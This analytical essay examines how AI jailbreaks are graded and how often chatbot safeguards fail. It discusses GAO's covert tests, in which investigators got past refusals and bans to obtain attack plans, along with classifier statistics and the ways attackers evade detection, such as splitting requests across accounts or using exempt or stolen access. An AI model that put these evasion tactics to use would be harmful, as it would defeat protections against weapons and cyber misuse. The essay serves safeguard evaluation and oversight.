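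A jailbreak technique scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, so a developer can lower a jailbreak's severity level by having its discoverer sign a confidentiality agreement as part of a bug bounty. The lower level is justified while the technique stays secret. But someone else may find it independently, and the score would then have to go up, so each level needs a date.

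### The same behaviour at a different level

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, software that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. It became public in December 2021 and caused a worldwide rush to repair systems. Anthropic uses it to show how its scale works over time.

In the first two of three related examples, someone in December 2021 jailbreaks a hypothetical model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it at the time, so the capability gain is high and the jailbreak is severe. In the third, someone does the same with a model today, but every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the jailbreak is graded level 0.

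Grading a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond what is already available is sensible for deciding how to respond, since there is little point in treating information that anyone can get from a free scanner as an emergency. It has a serious drawback as a measure of safeguards, because the grades also depend on what other tools can do. If a developer's safeguards fail in exactly the same way every year while rival models become better at hacking, each failure adds less capability, and the developer reports fewer severe jailbreaks each year without having improved its safeguards.

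A jailbreak's severity also depends on rivals' safeguards. If one company releases a strong model with weak safeguards, attackers can get the same help there, and the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks falls. Anthropic uses the same baseline to decide what Fable 5 should block. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and it is less strict about the rest. A rival's release of a strong model with weak safeguards would therefore also loosen Anthropic's rule about what to block.

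A regulator could deal with part of this by making each grade final on the day of the report and recording which tools the grader used for comparison. Graders would still compare new jailbreaks with a changing set of tools, so the regulator could also have them compare a sample with the tools of an earlier year. If the number of cases graded severe fell with the current tools as the baseline but not with the older ones, the safeguards probably hadn't improved.

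### Other scales and other graders

CNAS proposed its own scale a few days before Fable 5 returned. Three of its four axes overlap with Anthropic's. "Universality" is close to breadth, "unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is, and "diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. CNAS also rates capabilities that are already available low on "unlocks". Anthropic's baseline was convenient for Anthropic in the June dispute, but an outside analyst had already published much the same idea, perhaps independently.

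The remaining axis, "depth", has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It records whether a jailbreak works for one message, for a conversation or for a long task in which the model acts as an agent. This is a useful addition for grading jailbreaks used in cyber attacks, because one that works for hours could let the model carry out much of the attack, while one that gets a single answer leaves the attacker to do the rest.

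The more important difference is who does the grading. CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, grade it and decide what to make public. In June, testing on other models would have answered one of the disputed questions fairly quickly by showing what GPT-5.5 could do with the same software.

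Developers currently grade most jailbreaks of their own models themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, despite its contacts at many developers, has an uneven experience with them. Developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are, and decide for themselves when to make repairs. A severity scale gives both sides specific criteria to argue over, but the developer still makes the final decision.

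In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. The Forum's system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Rival firms are more likely to adopt a scale from their own industry body than one from a competitor. But a shared scale makes grades comparable only if graders give the same jailbreak similar scores. The Forum could test this by having several firms grade the same cases independently.

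### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

Some reported jailbreaks come from deliberate government testing rather than a researcher's chance discovery. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, searched for jailbreaks in spring 2026 by covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its investigators used the same products as ordinary users and were subject to account bans, which developers sometimes switch off for invited testers.

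After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: building a bomb that could cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO picked the four platforms because they were the most used in April 2026, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO also randomly labeled the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which platform produced which result.

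All four platforms produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours, with details such as targets, times and methods. In every test, the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past these obstacles with common techniques. A developer that counted blocked requests could truthfully report that its safeguards had worked many times during the test, even though they failed to stop the investigators from getting a plan.

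GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. The information in them wasn't new, but GAO found that the platforms could assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. The severity is hard to grade because a grader would see a large capability gain if they counted the time saved, but none if they counted only information that wasn't already public. Anthropic's cyber scale does give credit for speeding up experts. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison group working without AI, like the one in UK AISI's virus experiment.

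The scenarios also limit what the results show about the misuse that worries governments most, because neither involved biological or chemical weapons, and the grid plans used a drone and firearms, not hacking. Developers put their strongest safeguards on a few subjects, so a chatbot's safeguards may fail on requests about bombs but work much better on requests about biological weapons.

### Why a few successes give no rate

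All four platforms failed in the GAO's tests, a failure rate of 100%. But each platform faced only one scenario, and one success in one test is weak evidence of how often further attempts would succeed. If the true chance of success were only 5%, a single test would still succeed one time in 20. With 95% confidence, the true chance for each platform is therefore between about 5% and 100%. Even one success does prove that a platform's safeguards can fail against people using common techniques.

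The four results aren't enough to rank the platforms either. If one of the bomb tests had taken two hours and one of the grid tests ten, the difference might have come from the platform, the scenario or the investigators' luck. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Estimating a success rate would require many more attempts. Suppose five investigators each tried both scenarios on all four platforms, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. That would be 40 attempts, ten per platform, and up to 480 hours of work. If five of the ten attempts on a platform succeeded, the true rate for those scenarios could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Even this much larger test could only distinguish very good safeguards from very bad ones.

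Reports like the one about Fable 5 are even less informative about how often a safeguard fails, because nobody knows how many attempts were made. The researchers who found the jailbreak might have succeeded after three attempts or thirty thousand, and other people may have tried and given up without telling anyone. The government would have received the same report in each case. People report jailbreaks that work, so a collection of reports leaves out nearly all the failed attempts.

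### Adding up graded cases

A regulator could still ask developers how many jailbreaks they had confirmed at each level in a quarter. A developer might report 20 at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3. This separates trivial cases from serious ones, and an increase at the upper levels would be a good reason to ask questions. But the counts would depend on how hard people had looked for jailbreaks, as they do in a bug bounty.

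The number of jailbreaks reported at each severity level would depend on what counts as one jailbreak. Suppose a technique works on ten types of attack. If the developer reports it once, the technique gets a high score for breadth and perhaps a high level. If the developer reports each type of attack separately, the same technique may appear as ten narrow jailbreaks at a low level and none at a high one. The regulator would have to require developers to group reports by technique.

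A cautious developer that uses its discretion to raise the level of doubtful cases would report higher severity levels than a less careful rival with identical jailbreaks. Developers could avoid being penalized for caution by reporting both the initial and final levels. The regulator would use the initial level to compare developers and the final level to decide how urgently to act.

The counts can be combined into one number by giving each level a weight, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose firm A has 20 jailbreaks at level 1 and firm B has one at level 3. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, level 3 has a weight of 9, so A scores 20, B scores 9, and A looks worse. If each level is five times as serious, level 3 has a weight of 25, and B looks worse. Anthropic's draft describes each level only as "several times more serious than the last", which fits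 either choice.

Even with agreed weights, the sum would lose information a regulator needs. If each level weighs five times the one below, one critical jailbreak counts as much as 125 low ones, and a firm could offset it in the total by finding and fixing small problems, which few officials would accept. Reporting the count at each level takes only five numbers, so combining them saves little.

Severity grades also leave out how often people use a jailbreak. In software security, CVSS grades how severe a flaw is, and a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. Many severe software flaws are never exploited, and the same may be true of jailbreaks. If one researcher tried a level-3 jailbreak twice and hundreds of users copied another level-3 jailbreak, each jailbreak would add one to the count. To tell them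 apart, a developer has to look at what its users are doing.

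## Production traffic: what developers can and cannot see in real use

A developer that hosts its own model has records that outside testers lack, including what users asked, what the model answered and which safeguards acted. It can count blocked requests, flagged conversations, banned accounts and appeals against bans, but these counts only cover cases the safeguards detected. A regulator interested in failures wants to know how often users got harmful help that no safeguard detected. Those exchanges are also in the logs, but they aren't labelled as harmful, so the developer has to estimate how many there are.

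### Published figures on blocks, bans and appeals

The most detailed production figures are for Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues' version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic puts the next generation's refusal rate at 0.05%, which it calls an 87% drop. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores live traffic without acting on it.

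The size of the drop depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues also give a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their implementation of the older design, which would make the drop about a third. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses, so the block rate is partly the developer's choice. Cunningham and colleagues had set the threshold for their implementation of the older design so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

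A higher block rate does not mean stronger protection. Of the four designs tested in Anthropic's bug bounties, the oldest refused the most production traffic but also had the highest rate of serious finds. The two intermediate designs refused only 0.038% and 0.036% of that traffic.

What counts as a block also differs between products. When the newer classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at release). The same flag produces a refusal in the programming interface (API) unless the customer has opted in to a fallback, according to Anthropic's system card. A developer that counted only refusals could lower its block rate by moving customers to the fallback, without changing the classifiers.

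Appeals give some information about wrongful bans. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and 1,700 overturned bans, or about 3% of appeals. These figures aren't specific to weapons or hacking. The true share of wrongful bans could be higher or lower than 3%, because some wrongly banned users don't appeal and some rightly banned ones do. Appeals also give no information about harmful users whom Anthropic never banned.

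A count of detections is hard to interpret even when it changes a lot. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the second half of 2025, and lists 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026. Users may have uploaded more of this material, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. The unit also changed, from pieces of content to reports.

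### Misuse that developers discovered later

Developers find some misuse their safeguards failed to stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. In another, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

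These cases are valuable because they are confirmed failures in real use, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and nobody knows how many others it missed. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or the related Mythos models. That may be because their safeguards are stronger, but Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about two months of the period.

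For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 comes closer to giving a rate. The company had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February, it knew of none since it had launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. The share of days on which a public jailbreak works is a sensible measure to report because it depends on both how often jailbreaks appear and how quickly the developer fixes them.

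However, it leaves out jailbreaks that an attacker keeps private. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal forums and markets for these, and the firms had found none. The company admits it can't tell whether none were there or the firms had failed to get into the right places. Its bug bounty and outside testers did find private jailbreaks, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

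### Five misses in 100 million exchanges

An invented example shows why the block rate is a poor guide to how many harmful exchanges a classifier misses. Suppose a model handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. Both rates are realistic. In one test, Anthropic's first classifiers blocked about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The table compares this classifier with one that catches only half the harmful exchanges.

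| | Catches 95% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges blocked | 95 | 50 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 50,000 | about 50,000 |
| Share of all exchanges blocked | 0.050% | 0.050% |

The weaker classifier misses ten times as many harmful exchanges, but the total number of blocks, about 50,000, falls by only 45. The number of harmless exchanges blocked would vary by a couple of hundred from day to day by chance alone (√50,000 is about 224). A developer that watched only its block rate would not notice the tenfold increase in misses.

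Reading a random sample of the traffic is unlikely to find misses this rare. If there are five misses among 100 million exchanges, about 95% of random samples of a million would contain none. At one minute per exchange, reading one such sample would take more than eight years of full-time work. A sample would need about 45 million of the day's exchanges to have a 95% chance of including at least one miss.

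Random sampling works well for more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used random sampling at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next answer, and an AI judge checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. After release, the same judge checked real conversations with the new model.

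Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers could probably reduce.

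The method would not detect failures as rare as the misses in the example. Williams and colleagues estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only at rates of about 0.003% (three in 100,000) or higher. The invented classifier misses five in 100 million, a rate 600 times lower. The simulation also reuses messages from before the release, so it can't include jailbreaks that users invent afterwards.

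Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this weekly variation. So a change between two quarterly figures doesn't prove that a new model is better or worse.

### Reading more of the suspicious traffic

A developer can improve its chances of finding misses by reading more of the exchanges that its classifier scored as suspicious but did not block. It divides the allowed traffic into bands by score, reads a larger share of the high bands, and then corrects for having done so. Each miss found in a band stands for as many misses as there are exchanges in the band for every one read:

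estimated misses = sum over all bands of (misses found × exchanges in the band / exchanges read)

In the example, the classifier misses about 450 harmful exchanges out of 9 billion in a 90-day quarter. Suppose that 360 of these misses are among the 9 million exchanges that scored just below the blocking threshold. If reviewers read a random 100,000 exchanges from this band, they should find about four misses. Each represents 90 misses in the band, which gives the correct estimate of 360. With only four misses found, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 100 to 920. But a random sample of the same size from all traffic would almost certainly contain no misses.

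The other 90 misses are among nearly 9 billion exchanges with low scores. If reviewers read 100,000 of these as well, they will almost certainly find none. By the rule of three used earlier for testing hours, finding none is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3 in 100,000, or about 270,000 misses among the low-scoring exchanges. The developer can report a total near 360 only by assuming that few harmful exchanges get low scores.

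That assumption is weakest for the attacks that matter most, because a jailbreak refined until it gets past the classifier may well have a low score. The method therefore works well for finding ordinary harmful requests that narrowly escaped a block, but it often misses skilled attackers. Using a second, different classifier to define the bands would help, since a jailbreak designed to score low on one may still score high on the other.

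Anthropic's newer system already produces something like a high band. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and nearly all of that traffic is then allowed. At 100 million exchanges a day, 5.5 million would be sent on, so reviewers would have to select further among them.

### Planting requests with known answers

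A developer can also send its own harmful requests through ordinary accounts, mixed in with real traffic, and count how many get a harmful answer. It knows in advance how the safeguards should handle each request, so it doesn't have to search real users' traffic for misses.

This needs far fewer exchanges than sampling. If 50 of 1,000 planted requests get through, the miss rate for such requests is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 6.5%. The developer can then estimate the number of real misses from the number of real harmful requests it caught. If c is the number caught and m is the miss rate, then

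estimated misses = c × m / (1 − m)

With 95 caught and a miss rate of 5%, this gives five missed requests, which is correct. The developer still has to estimate c, because the harmful requests that the classifier blocked are mixed in with about 50,000 harmless ones it also blocked. Reviewers could do this by reading a tenth of the blocked requests and multiplying the number of harmful ones by ten.

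The estimate is accurate only if the classifier blocks planted requests about as often as real ones. Suppose the planted requests use last year's jailbreaks, which the classifier blocks 95% of the time, while real attackers use newer ones that it blocks half the time. If the classifier has blocked 95 real requests, it has also missed about 95, but the formula still gives an estimate of five missed. The planted accounts must also look ordinary, because account enforcement might treat an obvious test account differently from a real attacker's.

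Planted requests are most reliable for checking that the safeguards are running at all. According to its February Risk Report, Anthropic regularly sends the same test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checks that all three block the same content. This shows whether protection is consistent, but it would not detect a jailbreak that works on all three.

Such a check covers only the routes that somebody thinks to test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to give feedback. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. One planted request could have exposed the problem in minutes, but the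 February report did not include these platforms among the places where misuse could occur.

### Rescanning old conversations

Another way to look for misses is to run a newer model over old conversations, as Anthropic did after that failure. About 50,000 people had produced roughly 133 million exchanges on the unprotected platforms. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

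This is decent evidence that blatant misuse was rare, but weaker evidence about disguised misuse, because Sonnet 5 checked users' messages, not the models' answers, and a harmful exchange can begin with an innocent-looking request. Reading flagged transcripts shows only how many of the scanner's flags were false alarms. To learn how many harmful conversations it missed, staff would have to read some that it hadn't flagged, or test it on conversations already known to be harmful. The red-teaming exercises could supply those known cases, since Anthropic knew which contractors it had asked to seek harmful answers.

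A developer that rescans its logs with a new classifier can correct for that classifier's own misses if it knows how often they occur. Suppose the new classifier finds three harmful exchanges in a day's logs that the old one missed, and also flags 76 of the 95 that the old one caught. The new classifier seems to catch 80% of harmful exchanges, so the old one probably missed about four (3/0.8).

This assumes that the new classifier is as good at spotting the exchanges the old one missed as the ones it caught. Usually it will be worse, because both tend to struggle with the same exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separately trained classifiers agreed more closely on jailbreak attempts than the scores of a classifier and a check of the model's internal activity. Rescanning with a different kind of detector should therefore find more of the misses than rescanning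 with another classifier.

Staff also have to scan the right records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff found this set in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Most of these were tests rather than customers' conversations, but a search of customer logs could miss relevant records in the same way.

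Developers also can't rescan logs they have deleted. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that everyone who uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't rescan them with a classifier it finishes three months later. It could keep a small random sample for longer, but by the earlier arithmetic, that sample would probably contain no misses.

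Anthropic once planned to do this kind of monitoring routinely. Its May 2025 safeguards report described using more powerful classifiers, too slow for live use, to look for jailbreaks afterward. The company thought these classifiers might also measure how often users discovered jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the measure because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. That may be a reasonable way to allocate a safety team's time, but a regulator may want to know how often users discover jailbreaks even when the answer doesn't help the developer decide what to fix next.

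### Forecasting from small tests

A developer can also try to predict rare failures from tests too small to produce any. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by measuring how close each test request came to succeeding. The tests with repeated attempts showed that even a request the model nearly always refuses has some chance of success. In deployment, most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest chances.

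Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern in these highest chances, so a developer can test 1,000 requests and forecast the highest chance among 100,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most successful request in every 100 has a 0.01% (10^−4) chance of success, and the most successful in every 1,000 has a 0.1% (10^−3) chance. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, and under the pattern it shrinks by the same ratio each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The most successful request in 10,000 would then have a 0.6% (10^−2.25) chance, and the most successful in 100,000 a 2% (10^−1.69) chance.

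If p is a request's chance of success, its score is −log(−log p). For the highest-scoring requests, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in each test and extended it.

The forecasting method was tested on models from 2024, using 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. That margin is wide for a regulator comparing two quarters, but the forecast could still show a developer that a failure is likely at scale even though the test found none. In the main comparison, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method.

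The forecast assumes that real requests come from the same population as the test requests. That held in the experiment because one model wrote both sets. Real attackers write differently and, unlike the simulated ones, change their approach after a refusal. Much of the work also used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword as a proxy for success. Calculating that probability takes much less compute than generating and judging thousands of answers, but it doesn't directly measure whether the model gives useful help.

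The forecast also covers only harmful requests. To turn it into a number of misses, a developer would have to know how many harmful requests its users send, which is one of the things the developer is trying to estimate. The method could still improve the planted tests described above. If the developer measures each planted request's chance of success instead of recording one pass or fail, it can get some warning of future failures from the requests that nearly succeed.

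### Traffic that the estimates leave out

All of these methods describe only the traffic that a developer can examine. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API, the Codex coding tool and conversations with attached files. There are good reasons for these exclusions, mainly privacy and technical limits. But attackers can often move to the excluded traffic, for example by turning off data sharing or using the API, so harmful use may be more common there.

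When a customer runs a model through another company's cloud or inside its own product, the developer may see much less of how the model is used. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic writes that it can't monitor its models at other organisations nearly as well as inside the company. The passage is about models that might undermine their users' work, but the same limit applies to users who misuse the model. Planted requests may be the only way to measure safeguard failures in this traffic, because they don't require access to anyone's conversations.

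Some users are legitimately exempt from classifiers. Anthropic's February Risk Report describes a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions from the weapons classifiers, a few hundred other exempt users, and a government version for people with US security clearances. If an exempt user got help with a weapon, a classifier miss rate would leave the case out because no classifier was running, although a regulator would surely count it as a failure of the wider safeguards. Developers therefore need to report how much of their traffic is exempt.

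Stolen access makes this worse because the thief's requests look like a trusted customer's. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, they could use models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip.

An overall miss rate also doesn't show whether the misses are spread across many accounts or concentrated in a few. Anthropic expects that a non-expert who wanted to build a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If someone asks 40 harmful questions and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, they will get about two answers, which is unlikely to be enough. With a universal jailbreak, they might get all 40. A developer could have the same overall miss rate in both cases,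 depending on what its other users did, so it should also report how many accounts had misses and how many each had.

An attacker can defeat that count by spreading the questions over eight accounts, five on each. They can also break the project into questions that are harmless on their own, so that no single exchange is a miss even though the answers together amount to harmful help. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to work against its weapons classifiers, which it designed with such tactics in mind.

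To detect a project split across several accounts, a developer has to link those accounts, for example by payment details or network address. Linking accounts conflicts with protecting users' privacy. Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers before they analysed any conversation, so they can't tell from their data whether eight accounts belong to one person.

Reading conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. In the earlier example, reviewers who read 100,000 suspicious exchanges to find four misses would also read 99,996 harmless ones, many probably from students, doctors and researchers with ordinary questions about biology. A developer can reduce the intrusion by having a model read the conversations first and showing staff only those it flags, but the estimate then leaves out any misses the model doesn't flag.

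## Why the same rate means different things at different firms

Suppose two developers report that their safeguards fail on 2% of harmful requests. Even if they counted attempts the same way and their judges made the same errors, one firm's users might find it much easier to cause harm. The firms may disagree about which requests are harmful, and a failure at one may help an attacker far more than a failure at the other.

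### What each firm forbids

Developers usually test their safeguards against their own rules. Chouldechova and colleagues note that where company policy governs a model's behaviour, an attack succeeds if an expert would say the answer violates that policy. At a firm with fewer rules, fewer kinds of answer therefore count as failures.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that five developers had published by November 2025. All five banned illegal activities, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category of rules on developing weapons, and only Anthropic had one on attacking critical infrastructure. The comparison found no category on compromising computer systems in Google's or xAI's terms. A firm without one of these categories may still have banned such uses, since many of them are illegal. But a judge with only a general ban on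 illegal activity must decide much more for themselves than one with a list of forbidden weapons work.

A firm's policy also affects which test results count as failures. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking its cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic counted none of them, because all 11 relied on requests that its policy allows. In four cases the testers produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), though only with the help of a weaker model. A firm with a stricter policy might have reported four failures, or 11, for the same conversations. Anthropic's count of zero shows that the safeguards enforced its policy, but an attacker could still have gained something from the requests it allows.

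Developers are also strict about different subjects. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than other models because of its classifiers. On chemistry, OpenAI's models were more likely to give a flat refusal. The mix of biology and chemistry questions in a test would therefore affect which of the two firms looked stricter.

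### Anthropic's safety margin

Some developers deliberately block requests they don't consider harmful. Anthropic does this most openly for cyber security, where it has published how Claude Fable 5's classifiers treat each of the four request categories mentioned earlier.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Making or improving malware, sabotaging water or power systems | Block all of it |
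| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

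A classifier can't sort requests perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block anything that doesn't look very clearly safe. The low-risk and harmless requests blocked as a result make up what the company calls the safety margin. With a wider margin, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more legitimate ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

A jailbreak may get through only the margin. Anthropic says this was true of the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension. After the suspension, it tried to reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon researchers' report with eight other models, and all of them could do it, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The safeguards failed to block something Anthropic meant them to block, but the attacker gained nothing that weaker models wouldn't have provided.

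A wide margin can therefore make a careful firm look worse. In an invented example, one firm has no margin and fails on 2% of attempts to get seriously harmful help. Another fails on 1% of those attempts, but it also blocks a wide margin and fails on 8% of attempts to get material inside it. If testers divide their attempts equally between the two kinds of material, the second firm's overall rate is 4.5%, more than double the first firm's.

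Even if firms count only failures in the two most serious categories, their rates may not be comparable, because each firm might draw the lines between categories differently. Anthropic counts this way in its own test of what Fable 5.1's classifiers catch, and some of its distinctions are narrow. For example, it classes debugging malware as prohibited but taking malware apart to see how it works as benign. Its cyber classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware, so a jailbreak that produced such a scam wouldn't count as a cyber failure at Anthropic, though it might at another firm.

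### Failures that give different amounts of help

A 5% failure rate on a weak model may matter less than a 0.5% rate on a strong one. If attackers try both models equally often, the strong model is more dangerous when each of its failures helps the attacker more than ten times as much.

OpenAI's models show how this can happen in practice. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor Astra refused 91.5%. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of nearly five. But Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber security, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. If a harmful answer from Astra helps an attacker five times as much as one from Sol, the better refusal rate has only kept the danger about level.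 (Other safeguards may stop some of the requests that a model doesn't refuse, so neither figure is a failure rate for the whole product.)

Nobody can say whether five is the right factor, because estimates of how much stronger one model is than another vary between capability tests. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) with Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131, a ratio of 1.9. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 reached the top score on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four, a ratio of more than four, but the two models were almost equally likely to find some flaw, at 78.7% and 79.4%. All these tests measure what a model can do alone, not how much it adds to the tools an attacker already has.

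A regulator also can't tell from the firms' own danger ratings which model would be more useful to an attacker. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced Astra's rating and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, but the two companies define their levels differently and ran different tests.

Pooling results across one firm's models causes the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, which can't help a malicious user as much. A single rate for the whole company would count a jailbreak of Opus 5 the same as a jailbreak of Fable 5.

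### Who is asking, and by what route

A failure rate can also vary by route within one product. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful requests in seven languages. The model failed to respond harmlessly to 5.33% of requests through the API, with no added instructions, and 0.47% in the company's own app, which gives the model standing safety instructions. The API failure rate was about 11 times as high. Both tests left out the production classifiers. They also covered subjects such as illegal drugs, with deliberately strict grading, so neither figure is a rate for weapons. But a firm whose customers mostly use an app could report a much lower failure rate than a firm that mostly sells API access, even if they had the same model.

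Who is asking can matter more than the route. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows GPT-5.5 refusing by default to write a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw, but writing it for a security professional whom OpenAI has vetted. The same answer would be a safeguard failure on a default account and the intended service on a vetted one, so a test result means little unless the tester states which kind of account they used.

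OpenAI now has two levels of trusted access for cyber work, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. GPT-6.2 Astra refuses less only under Red. Only organisations can apply for Red, and an approved user must still switch it on for a given request. A separate OpenAI programme gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use biology. Anthropic began more restrictively, with only about 40 organisations getting access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

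Once such a programme gives professionals their own tier, a developer can be stricter with the general public, and its public failure rate may fall. Some of the risk moves to the trusted tier, where the safeguards fail if the developer approves the wrong person or somebody steals an approved account. The risk of theft is presumably why OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models. A firm without a trusted tier has to serve both groups under the same safeguards, so its single rate covers both.

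Developers also differ in what they know about ordinary users. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk, so a tester with a fresh account may succeed more often than an attacker with a suspicious history. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the June order by shutting out everyone.

### How long a failure lasts

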